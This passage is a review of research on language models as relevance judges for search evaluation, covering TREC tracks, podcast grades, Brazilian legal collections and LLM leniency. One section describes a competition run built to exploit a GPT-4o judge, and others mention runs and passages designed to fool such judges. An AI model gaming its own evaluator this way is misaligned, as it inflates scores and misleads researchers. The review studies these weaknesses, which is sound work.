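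Some disagreements were over passages that required inference. One passage described the Roman general Marius in a series of clues without naming him. UMBRELA gave it the top grade, but the assessor rejected it. In another case, the assessor seems to have made a mistake. The query was about high cancer rates on "the east coast", and the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA rejected the passage, and the researchers agreed.

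Upadhyay and colleagues also tried two ways of combining UMBRELA with human assessors. For 29 other topics, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded as irrelevant, and the assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. For another 30, the assessors saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Both methods cut the number of passages to judge by about 40%. But neither produced a ranking of search systems that was noticeably closer to the fully manual ranking than the one UMBRELA produced alone, so the researchers saw no obvious benefit in having people edit the model's work.

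That comparison put the mixed methods at a disadvantage relative to UMBRELA. UMBRELA graded the same 27 topics as the unaided assessors, but each mixed method covered a different set, and a change of topics alone can change how systems rank. If the mixed methods did about as well as UMBRELA despite this disadvantage, human editing may have helped after all.

### Disagreeing about passages, agreeing about systems

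A judge that is unreliable on individual passages can still be reliable when comparing systems. In an invented example, systems A and B each return ten passages for a query, with none in common, and a human and a model judge all 20.

| Passages judged relevant | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Among A's ten | 8 | 6 |
| Among B's ten | 4 | 3 |
| Among A's first two | 2 | 1 |
| Among B's first two | 1 | 2 |

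Suppose only five passages are on both assessors' lists of relevant items, four from system A and one from system B. The assessors then disagree about 11 of the 20 passages, and their Jaccard overlap is 31%. Yet both find twice as many relevant passages in A's results as in B's. The disagreements affect both systems, so they largely cancel out.

If only the first two results count, the human prefers search engine A and the model prefers B, because they disagree about one passage from each. Across the full lists, the same two disagreements would only change the human's count from 8–4 in A's favor to 7–5.

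Nearly equal systems cause the same problem. In the earlier example, where the gap shifts at random with each new assessor, a lead of 0.03 was fairly safe over 48 topics. Over 27 topics, a lead of 0.005 would become a deficit about 40% of the time. A high correlation across 77 runs comes mainly from easy comparisons between strong and weak systems. Researchers with a new method usually want to know whether it beats the best existing ones, which is a much closer comparison.

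### The order of the best systems

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judging for comparing systems in tests like TREC's. Clarke and Dietz (2024) looked at the same data and disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Among the 60 best runs by human judgement, tau was still 0.84, but among the best 20 it was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs of runs were in opposite order. UMBRELA's top run came fifth with the human assessors, and the assessors' top run came sixth with UMBRELA.

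Some of that drop would occur with any judge. Removing the weak runs leaves those that are hardest to tell apart, and two human assessors would probably disagree more about these too. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the differences, since there were only 27 topics. The data can't show how much of the disorder among the top runs is due to the model, because that would require a second set of human judgements.

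In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined five earlier years of TREC using grades from GPT-4. They added rank-biased overlap and a version of tau, both of which give more weight to the top of the ranking. They set rank-biased overlap so that the first three or four systems matter most. The table shows their results for rankings by nDCG.

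| TREC year | Kendall's tau | Top-weighted tau | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 2022 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The top-weighted tau was lower than the ordinary tau every year, but only by 0.01 to 0.08. Rank-biased overlap was almost perfect in two years and not much above 0.5 in two others, so the ordinary tau is a poor guide to whether the top runs are in the right order. With average precision instead of nDCG, the overlap was between 0.11 and 0.52. Some runs moved by more than 40 places in the ranking.

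Otero and colleagues also tested whether the same differences between systems are statistically significant under GPT-4's grades as under human judgement. With equal numbers of topics and nDCG as the score, GPT-4's grades detected 83% to 94% of the differences that were significant under human judgement. But they also produced a significant difference for 36% to 67% of the pairs of systems that didn't differ significantly under human judgement. A developer relying on GPT-4's grades could easily announce an improvement that human assessors wouldn't confirm.

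A serious limitation of their study, however, is that GPT-4 and the human assessors graded different topics, so any discrepancy could come from the change of judge, the change of topics, or both. Even if humans graded both sets of topics, some conclusions would differ, and the study doesn't measure how many.

### When the judge resembles the competitors

Clarke and Dietz report that one of the misplaced runs in 2024 was built to exploit automatic judging. It combined the top 20 results from 15 preliminary runs. GPT-4o graded these results and then compared the best ones in pairs to produce a final order. UMBRELA, which also uses GPT-4o, ranked the run fifth, while the human assessors ranked it 28th.

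Ranking with a language model can also improve results. A second run from the same team re-ranked the organisers' standard results with a different prompt, which moved them from ninth to fourth place in the human assessors' evaluation. An LLM judge that favours systems built on language models may therefore be partly right.

To see what would happen if everybody did this, Clarke and Dietz re-ranked all the runs by UMBRELA's grades. Most runs improved according to the human assessors, but the tau between human and automatic rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63 among the best 60, and to −0.40 among the best five. The last figure means little, because a random order of five systems would have a tau that low about a quarter of the time. The scores are better evidence, since twelve runs now had an nDCG above 0.95 according to UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to the human assessors. UMBRELA's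 scores were so high because its grades had also determined the rankings.

Soboroff, who works at NIST, argues more generally that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving relevant documents, so a good enough judge could serve as the search engine. No system can score higher than a ranking that exactly follows the judgements researchers treat as correct. If a better system finds a relevant document that the judge rejected, the system's score falls. When this year's model makes the judgements, next year's model could therefore score lower because it is better at finding relevant documents.

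Soboroff acknowledges that human judgements impose the same kind of limit. But search engines exist to serve people, so human performance is a sensible ideal rather than an arbitrary one like a language model's.

An AI judge's mistakes may do less harm when they are random than when the systems it evaluates share them. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of passages and makes its mistakes at random. A flawless system would agree with it on 80% of passages, and a system that is right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 74%, so the better system would still score higher. But a system built on the judge's own model would agree with it on every passage and score higher than both, despite being right about only 80%. Balog and colleagues found signs of shared mistakes when one Gemini model judged another's ranking.

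The 2024 comparison, which Soboroff co-wrote, cites his objections and proposes to "let empirical analyses have the last word". But more data of the same kind can't settle the matter for the critics. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues, including Clarke and Dietz, had already found a tau of 0.86 between rankings based on human grades and rankings based on GPT-3.5's grades, and still advised against replacing people. Clarke and Dietz hold that only a person with a real task can say what is useful. TREC's assessors don't quite meet that standard either, because, as Soboroff points out, they judge which documents they would include in a report that they never write.

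### Collections with few relevant documents

Web queries often have dozens of relevant passages, but queries on specialised collections may have only a handful. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) built a test collection from 14,469 rules and regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded documents for 46 queries as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Based on their average grades, about 6.5 documents per query were at least partially relevant.

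In February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 graded the same 812 pairs of queries and documents. Each model used two prompts, one of which asked for a short explanation before the grade. The models' agreement with individual auditors ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. The auditors agreed with one another at 0.55 to 0.73.

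Fernandes and colleagues then ranked 15 search systems by each assessor's grades and compared each ranking with the one based on the auditors' average grades. They scored the systems on four measures: precision and recall in the first ten results, nDCG@10, and mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on how high the first relevant result appears.

| Kendall's tau with the ranking from the auditors' average | Precision | Recall | nDCG@10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
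|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six combinations of model and prompt | 0.79–0.87 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.83–0.94 |
| Two auditors who skipped 7 pairs each | 0.85–0.90 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Two auditors who skipped 87 and 99 pairs | 0.67–0.86 | 0.16–0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77–0.79 |

Fernandes and colleagues follow Voorhees in treating two rankings as equivalent when their tau is 0.9 or more. The models often reached this level for nDCG@10 and mean reciprocal rank but never for precision or recall. Precision and recall fell short because they count relevant documents, and there were few to count. The cutoff of ten isn't enough to explain the shortfall, since nDCG@10 has the same cutoff. On average, the best and worst systems differed by only half a relevant document per query in their first ten results (1.9 and 1.4). With 6.5 relevant documents, moving one into or out of the first ten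 changes a query's recall by about 15 percentage points.

The kind of mistake probably matters too. The models accepted many documents that the auditors had rejected, often rating them partially relevant. Precision counts any accepted document in full, but nDCG gives only reduced credit for a partially relevant one.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a model may be a steadier judge than a single person, because some auditors' rankings were further from the average than the models'. The table gives only limited support for this. The two auditors with the lowest scores skipped the most documents, which may have distorted their rankings. The two who judged almost every document scored at least as high as the best models on nDCG@10, although their own grades were part of the average. On mean reciprocal rank, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 scored slightly higher than both of these auditors.

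Fernandes and Pereira got similar results with a newer model, Jev, in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (October 2026). Jev returns structured decisions and probabilities instead of text, and it costs much less to run than a large chatbot. On the same collection, its tau was 0.92 for nDCG@10 and 0.90 for mean reciprocal rank. Fernandes and Pereira didn't repeat the test with precision or recall, the two scores that had caused the difficulty.

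### Sending the doubtful documents to people

If a model can judge most documents well enough, human assessors could focus on those where its judgments are least certain. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees, Sakai and Soboroff, 2024) presents a four-step method for this called LARA.

1. The model estimates the probability of each grade for every document.
2. A person judges the document for which the two likeliest grades are closest in probability.
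3. A statistical model compares the human judgements so far with the language model's probabilities and corrects the probabilities for bias. If people accept only a third of the documents that the model rates at 60%, for example, it lowers that figure.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the budget runs out, and the corrected probabilities then determine the grades of all the remaining documents.

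Takehi and Sakai tested LARA on four TREC collections with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. They compared each resulting ranking of systems with the ranking based on all the human judgements. In the table, "people only" means that assessors judged the top results from each system until the same budget ran out.

| Kendall's tau with the full human ranking | Model only | LARA, people judge 1 in 64 | People only, 1 in 64 | LARA, people judge 1 in 8 | People only, 1 in 8 |
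|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-7 | 0.861 | 0.903 | 0.751 | 0.936 | 0.922 |
| TREC-8 | 0.788 | 0.882 | 0.699 | 0.925 | 0.913 |
| Robust 2004 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.756 | 0.968 | 0.898 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.771 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

LARA improved the results most where the model performed worst. On TREC-8, having people judge one document in 64, or about 1,360 instead of 87,000, raised tau from 0.788 to 0.882. With the model's grades alone, one of the 131 systems fell 99 places below its proper rank, but when LARA had people judge one document in eight, the largest fall was 18 places.

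The bias correction accounts for most of the gain. With the same 1,360 judgements on TREC-8, choosing documents at random gave a tau of 0.789, and choosing the least certain ones without correcting the grades of the rest gave 0.794. This may partly explain why human editing seemed to help so little in 2024, when the assessors' changes affected only the passages they looked at. In LARA, each human judgement also improves the grades of documents that nobody reads.

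LARA also fits an exception Soboroff allows for a judge that has learned from human judgements on the test's own topics and so has more information than the systems it grades. But the test collections were old and public, so Llama's training data may have included some of the human judgements. Rewording the prompt also raised the unaided model's tau on TREC-8 from 0.788 to 0.871, almost as large a gain as the 1,360 human judgements produced.

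### TREC in 2025 and 2026

TREC's 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation kept its human assessors. As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, the organisers replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences. GPT-4.1 divided each request into simple parts, which people checked. A passage got a 2 if it dealt with one part, a 3 for two or three parts, and a 4 for four or more.

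The organisers also invited teams to submit automatic judgements, and five groups entered 36 sets. The best agreement with the human assessors was between 0.30 and 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The academics who regraded web passages for Parry and colleagues agreed even less with the original assessors on TREC's four grades. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scales differ, but it shows that 0.34 doesn't by itself mean the models did worse than a second person would have.

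In *TREC Auto-Judge*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues proposed a 2026 competition between LLM judges across several TREC tasks. Teams would submit their grades in October, before NIST released the human ones in November, so no model could have learned the answers. The scoring would include a separate tau for the top systems, where Clarke and Dietz had found the most disagreement. In later years, the organisers would add runs designed to fool the judges. Dietz is one of the coordinators and Clarke is an adviser. The proposal encourages researchers to use the winning judge when they can't get human assessments.

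## Podcast judgements re-examined by a second group of experts

In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) asked three other experts to judge some of the worst disagreements between LLM judges and TREC's human assessors. The experts tended to agree with the models, so some of the official grades were probably wrong, even though researchers usually count such disagreements as the model's mistakes. But the study can't show how many grades were wrong, and the experts worked from the same limited material as the models.

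### Five models and two years of podcasts

TREC ran a podcast search task in 2020 and 2021, using about 100,000 English-language episodes from Spotify. Software transcribed the audio, with some errors, and the organisers divided each transcript into two-minute segments. The segments overlap by a minute and can start in the middle of a sentence. Each year had 50 topics, and each topic had a single assessor.

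Mansour and colleagues had five language models grade the same 18,284 pairs of topic and segment. The models were GPT-4o and four smaller open-weight models (Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), all from 2024 and now well out of date. They tried three prompts on a tenth of the pairs and kept the one whose grades best matched the official ones. That prompt told the models to be strict.

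They then ranked the competing search systems by each set of grades and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The last row of the table gives the number of segments that the official assessors found relevant, taken from TREC's *Podcasts Track results* for 2020 and 2021.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Search systems | 28 | 27 |
| Kendall's tau with the official ranking, by model | 0.81–0.84 | 0.60–0.72 |
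| Pairs of systems in opposite order | 8–10% | 14–20% |
| Segments with an official 0 but a 2 or 3 from every model | 234 | 1,014 |
| Segments with an official 2 or 3 but a 0 from the models | 11 | 28 |
| Officially relevant segments | 2,096 | 1,540 |

In 2020 the top three systems kept their places. In 2021 the systems officially ranked third and fourth dropped by one to five places, depending on the model, and the eighth fell by as many as twelve. The 13th-ranked system rose into the top six.

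The 1,014 segments that only the models labelled relevant could explain much of this reshuffling. If all of them were relevant, 2021 would have had about two-thirds more relevant segments than the official assessors found, and the systems that retrieved them should have scored higher. In 2020 the increase would have been only 11%.

Another possible explanation is that the 2021 systems may have been closer in quality, in which case any new judge would have reshuffled them more. Mansour and colleagues also suspect that the models favour systems that match words over those that match meanings. One simple word-matching system rose from 22nd to 15th place when Gemma 2 did the grading. The researchers had no second set of human grades for the whole pool, so they couldn't tell how much the ranking would have changed if a different person had graded it.

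### Three experts and 22 pairs

The official grade differed from the majority vote of the five models by more than two points in 826 pairs, or 4.5%. Grades ran from 0 to 3, so in each of these pairs one grade was "irrelevant" and the other was the top grade. Mansour and colleagues drew 22 of these pairs at random, and three senior researchers in information retrieval graded them independently.

The table shows how much the experts agreed with everyone else, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can also account for how far apart two grades are. A negative value means that two assessors tend to give opposite grades.

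| Agreement with | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other two experts | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.82 | 0.73, 0.82 |
| The models' majority vote | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| The official assessors | −0.66 | −0.77 | −0.55 |

Each expert agreed with the models about as closely as with the other experts, which is a strong result for the models. The negative alphas add little to it, because Mansour and colleagues chose pairs on which the models and the official assessors had given opposite grades. Anyone who agreed with the models therefore had to disagree with the assessors. If each of the 22 pairs had received a 0 from one side and a 3 from the other, alpha between the two sides would have been −0.95 regardless of who was right. The reported figure is −0.76, so the grades on some pairs were probably slightly closer.

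The models usually gave higher grades than the official assessors. If the 826 pairs were as lopsided as the counts in the first table, the official assessors had rejected nearly all of the 22 segments. The experts' verdict would then be evidence that official assessors missed relevant segments, but it would provide almost no evidence of how often they accepted irrelevant ones. Mansour and colleagues see their result as support for Sormunen's 2002 study. Both studies found large differences between assessors, but Sormunen's students were stricter than TREC's assessors, while these experts seem to have been more generous.

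### What the experts could see and hear

The official assessors could listen to the audio and read the transcript on either side of each segment, as Jones, Carterette and colleagues (2021) explain in *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview*. The models and the three experts had only transcripts. The experts worked from a spreadsheet with the query, the topic description and two minutes of transcript. Their instructions were the prompt given to the models, plus some information about the types of query. Mansour and colleagues mention no grades in the spreadsheet, so the experts probably didn't see those given by the models or the official assessors. But using the same text and instructions as the models made the experts more likely to give the same grades as the models.

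The missing audio may not have mattered much, because according to *Podcast Metadata and Content* (2021), the official assessors mainly read the transcript and listened only if they needed to. The missing surrounding text probably mattered more. For example, one topic asked for a podcast interview with the musician Sam Bush. Two minutes of talk about bluegrass could easily be mistaken for part of that interview, even if the rest of the episode made clear that the guest was somebody else.

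Assessors also needed context to apply TREC's grading scale, which gave higher grades to segments that were good places to start listening. Even a highly relevant segment might get only a 1 if it came from well into a discussion. Someone who sees only two minutes of text can't always tell how long the discussion has been going on. This missing context could explain why an official grade was a point or two lower, but not why it was 0.

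Another rule could explain some of the zeros. In 2021, ten of the 50 topics were searches for one particular item. TREC (2021), in its *Podcasts Track Guidelines*, told assessors to give that item the top grade and everything else a 0. In one sample topic, somebody had read about a podcast on bias in college admissions and wanted to find it. A model or an outside expert can see that a segment is about bias in admissions, but not whether it comes from the right podcast. On such a topic, an official 0 and a 3 from the models could both be reasonable.

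These ten topics probably can't account for all 1,014 segments, because the models would have had to give high grades to most of what the systems found for those topics. Mansour and colleagues don't break down the disagreements by type of topic, but they have published the models' grades, so other researchers could.

### Why extreme cases can't give an error rate

Even if the official assessors were wrong about all 826 pairs, their error rate would be only 4.5%. The true rate could be higher or lower. The experts didn't judge the milder disagreements, on which they might have been more divided. They also didn't check pairs on which the models and the official assessor agreed, where both could have been wrong.

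Comparing one person with a majority of five models also puts the person at a disadvantage. If one model makes a mistake, the other four can outvote it, but nobody corrects the official assessor's mistakes. If one person and five models each got 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another, the models' majority vote would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. When the person and the majority disagreed, the person would be wrong in about 98% of cases, despite being as reliable as each model. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the actual effect is smaller, but comparing one person with one model would still be fairer.

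Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new test and an older, imperfect one give different results for the same patient. They can run a third test on only those patients to decide which result was right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, notes that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates.

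The bias comes from rechecking only the documents on which the model and the official grades disagree. Suppose the official grades are right for 900 of 1,000 documents, and a model judges each document by tossing a coin. It will agree with about 500 of the official grades. If a perfect judge then rechecks the other 500, the model will turn out to be right on about 50 of them, and its score will rise from 50% to 55%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the model and the official grades were both wrong on about 50 of the documents that weren't rechecked.

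In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and TREC's assessors judged whether a cited passage fully supported a sentence, partly supported it or didn't support it at all, which is a different task from judging relevance. Another person then regraded from scratch a random sample of 537 of their disagreements, which included disagreements of every size. On topics where the assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases, with the assessor in 31% and with neither in 18%.

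GPT-4o still did better than the assessors, but the result was not one-sided. Some of the assessors' grades were plainly wrong. One assessor found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Other disagreements may have been about where to draw the line between grades. Across the 537 cases, half of the new judge's grades were "full support", about half of GPT-4o's were "partial support", and 47% of the assessors' were "no support".

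### The 89 mistakes in 94 cases

In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, grade web passages from TREC's 2019 test. The worst disagreements were over 94 passages, about 1% of the total, that the human assessors had called irrelevant but the model, with reasoning turned on, gave the top grade. Benescu and de Jong conclude that the assessors were wrong on 89 of these and the model was wrong on five.

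The figure of 89 appears to come from their own reading of the passages, as they don't mention any other judges. They can't have been blind to the source of the grades, because they knew that every passage on the list had a 3 from the model and a 0 from a person. They also had a theory to support, that people overlook relevant passages whose wording doesn't resemble the query.

They print 11 of the 89 cases, and most do look like human mistakes. For example, the assessors gave a 0 to a correct definition of an exon (a part of a gene). They also gave a 0 to a passage saying that Charles de Gaulle airport is 25 km north-east of Paris, although the query asked whether the airport was in the main part of the city.

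At least two of the 11 are doubtful. For the query "example of monotonic function", the passage describes a percentage that rose "monotonically" from one election to the next, which would not help a mathematics student much. For a query about the flea's life cycle, the passage describes adults that lay their eggs on moist soil, which sounds more like fungus gnats, a pest of potted plants. The true number of human mistakes is therefore probably below 89, though it could still be a large majority of the 94.

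*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* draws on the same 2019 test but treats the human grades as correct, so it would count all 94 cases as overrating by the model. Independent judges would have to regrade the passages to show which interpretation is more accurate.

Benescu and de Jong suggest that trained annotators could compare the human and model grades and decide which are right, perhaps with access to the model's reasoning. But annotators who read that reasoning would know which grade was the model's, and its arguments might sway them. In Thakur and colleagues' study, assessors who saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% for assessors who worked unaided. The two groups covered different topics, so seeing the model's grade may not account for the whole difference.

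### Errors and differences of purpose

Blind re-judging is most useful when the judges have a clear standard. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) examined a 2009 TREC test in which reviewers decided which documents a company would have to hand over in a lawsuit. The competing teams could appeal these decisions, and senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of them.

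Grossman and Cormack took a random sample of the overturned decisions and sorted the documents into those that clearly met the legal request, those that clearly didn't, and those that were "arguable". Fewer than 10% were arguable. In the other cases, either the reviewer or the senior lawyer had made a mistake. An independent check would have been stronger, because Grossman and Cormack did the sorting themselves and had helped to run the TREC test. But the "arguable" category is useful because it lets judges say that both answers are reasonable.

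They also showed that people can disagree widely even when there is a correct answer. Eleven volunteers, mostly lawyers and judges, were asked to pick out, without a ruler, which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide. They made nine different selections, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

A ruler would have settled every case in that game. Detailed written rules and a senior lawyer come fairly close to doing the same for legal documents. But when people search for their own purposes, only they can say what would have been useful. New judges can discover that an assessor overlooked a sentence or confused two people with the same name, but not which podcast the searcher had in mind or whether the searcher already knew the information in a segment.

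The same limit would apply to the food-systems study. Outside experts given only the project's written brief might well have sided with Claude, but that wouldn't prove the researchers chose the wrong papers for their purpose.

A better test of the podcast grades would start with a random sample of all the pairs, including those on which the models and the official assessors agreed. The new judges would have the full episode and TREC's rules, wouldn't see any earlier grades, and could mark a case as arguable. The researchers would then have to ask the person who wrote the topic about the arguable cases.

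## Why models mark more items as relevant than people do

When the podcast models disagreed sharply with TREC's assessors, the models had nearly always accepted a segment that a person had rejected. Most comparisons between models and people also find that models mark more items as relevant. Often this is because the model applies a lower threshold for relevance. When relevant items are rare, ordinary mistakes add more relevant marks than they remove, and some models give too much weight to the words of the query.

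### Which facts about a user matter to an answer

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied how chatbots should use what they know about a person. They used a model to extract facts about 47 people, such as being creative or writing software, from those people's public chatbot conversations. They then paired these facts with 41 new prompts. For each of 3,969 pairs, three paid annotators and five models judged whether the fact should affect the answer.

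Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.426 between two people, 0.597 between two models, and 0.300 between a model and a person.

The table compares the models with the annotators' majority vote, which accepted about 18% of the facts. The first column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

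| Model | Facts marked relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 27% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 47% | 36% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 33% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43% | 35% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 37% | 84% |

The models found most of the facts that people considered relevant, but about two-thirds of the facts the models accepted were ones people did not consider relevant. Rejecting every fact would have matched the majority vote 82% of the time, while none of the five models matched it more than 72% of the time.

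The instructions may have encouraged the models to mark so many facts as relevant. A fact counted if it would change the answer in any way, even implicitly, which taken literally includes almost anything. For example, one user asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, marked the user's creativity as relevant because a creative person might appreciate more examples. The annotators seem to have counted a fact only if it would make a worthwhile difference. Zhang and colleagues report that refining the prompt helped only slightly.

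The human figures also come from a selected group. Seven people took part in a pilot, and the researchers dropped two whose proportions of yes and no answers were far from the others'. They then chose three whose kappas with one another were between 0.4 and 0.6. A less selective study would probably have found more disagreement among people, and perhaps some annotators as lenient as the models. The researchers also did not ask the users which facts they would want a chatbot to consider.

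### The same order with a lower bar

Suppose a person and a model rank 100 facts in the same order. The person accepts the first 20, and the model accepts those 20 plus some ranked below them.

| Facts the model accepts | Facts on which they agree | Model's precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 40 | 80 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 50 | 70 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 60 | 60 | 33% | 0.29 |

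With 60 accepted facts, kappa is 0.29 and precision is 33%, much like the real results, even though the two agree completely on which facts matter more. If the researchers had asked each for a top 20, the lists would have been identical.

People and models don't rank facts identically, so the threshold can't fully explain Zhang and colleagues' results. A rough calculation shows how much it might explain. If each assessor's underlying scores follow a bell curve, two people who each accept a fifth of the facts will have a kappa of 0.426 when their scores correlate at about 0.67. The last column of the table gives the expected kappa if every pair of assessors, human or model, had that correlation and differed only in how many facts they accepted.

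| Pair | Actual average kappa | Expected from thresholds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A model and a person | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Two models | 0.60 | 0.44 |

On these assumptions, the models' lower threshold for calling a fact relevant accounts for most of the gap between 0.43 and 0.30, and a model's ranking of the facts would match an annotator's nearly as well as a second annotator's would. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are "unreliable proxies for human relevance judgment", which is fair for the yes-or-no answers they collected. But their data don't show that the models are bad at judging which facts matter most. They could have tested this by asking each model to pick the most relevant fifth of the facts.

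### Training on human labels

Zhang and colleagues also trained two small models on the annotators' majority vote. They turned RoBERTa, an older language model, into a yes-or-no classifier. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning: it made five attempts at each decision and received a reward for matching the majority.

| Model | Facts marked relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
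| Qwen3-4B before training | 63% | 27% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 20% | 61% | 67% |
| RoBERTa after training | 18% | 61% | 61% |

After training, Qwen3-4B accepted about as many facts as people did. Its kappa with the majority vote, calculated from the published figures, rose from 0.19 to 0.57. Each annotator's kappa with the majority was above 0.7, but those values are inflated because the annotators' own votes helped to form the majority.

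Part of the improvement came from a stricter threshold for relevance. By the same bell-curve reasoning, a stricter threshold alone would have given Qwen3-4B a precision of about 49% and a recall of about 54%. The actual figures were better, so training probably also changed which facts the model rated as more relevant. In the music theory example, the trained model reasoned that the question asked for a basic definition, so the user's creativity shouldn't change the answer.

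RoBERTa's test covered only five of the 41 prompts, and Qwen3-4B's probably did too. Both models also learned from the same three people who supplied the test answers, so they might do worse when tested on other annotators' answers.

### Ordinary mistakes in a mostly irrelevant pool

A model can mark too many items as relevant without being lenient. Suppose 150 of 1,000 passages are relevant, and a model misjudges 20% of the relevant passages and 20% of the irrelevant ones. It rejects 30 relevant passages and accepts 170 irrelevant ones, so it marks 290 passages as relevant, almost twice the correct number. The mistakes add more passages than they remove because far more passages are irrelevant than relevant.

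*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* tested four small open-weight models on web passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tests. On TREC's four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. The average excess was 0.5 to 0.9 of a grade. When the models gave yes-or-no answers, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. The researchers see this as a bias common to all the models.

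Those percentages are shares of all passages, most of which were irrelevant. In Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, which uses the same TREC data, assessors marked 27% of the passages in the 2019 set and 15% in the 2020 set as relevant. The 2019 error rates look different when calculated separately for relevant and irrelevant passages.

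| Model, 2019 passages | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected | All passages marked relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 28% | 23% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 28% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 41% | 35% |

Gemma was clearly lenient. Mistral was about as likely to reject a relevant passage as to accept an irrelevant one, and Llama was more likely to reject a relevant one. All four models still marked more passages as relevant than the assessors did. The 2020 results are similar. The assessors may also have missed some relevant passages that the models accepted, since Benescu and de Jong found several apparent human errors in the 2019 data.

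Base rates explain less in the personalisation study, where the five untrained models really were lenient. They accepted 31% to 57% of the facts that the majority had rejected, but rejected only 2% to 18% of those the majority had accepted.

One possible reason models are more lenient is that they usually judge each item alone. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, point out that a person may rate a document very relevant, then see a better one and judge later documents more strictly. A model that grades every passage separately can't adjust its standard this way. It also has no information about whether the pool contains five relevant passages or fifty.

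Comparing passages in pairs removes the need for a relevance threshold, but the small models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* still struggled with it. The researchers showed them pairs in which the assessors had graded one passage higher, once in each order. In 24% to 45% of pairs, a model changed its preference when the order changed. It chose the lower-graded passage both times in only 4% to 10% of pairs. When a model made the same choice both times, it agreed with the assessors in 85% to 93% of cases. The main weakness was therefore a failure to tell passages apart, not a consistent preference for worse ones.

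The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. In about three-quarters of the pairs where a model contradicted itself, it gave each answer a probability above 95%.

### Query words and passage length

A passage can repeat a question without answering it. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues tested whether such passages mislead models. Nine models graded 4,222 web passages from TREC's 2021 and 2022 tests. TREC's assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant. GPT-4o, with three prompts, marked 32% to 41% relevant, while Cohere's Command-R+ marked 70% to 84%.

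Passages that models wrongly marked as relevant contained more of the query's words than those they correctly rejected (for GPT-4, an average of 80% versus 69%). This difference doesn't prove that the matching words caused the mistakes, because passages with more of them are also more likely to be on topic and so harder to judge.

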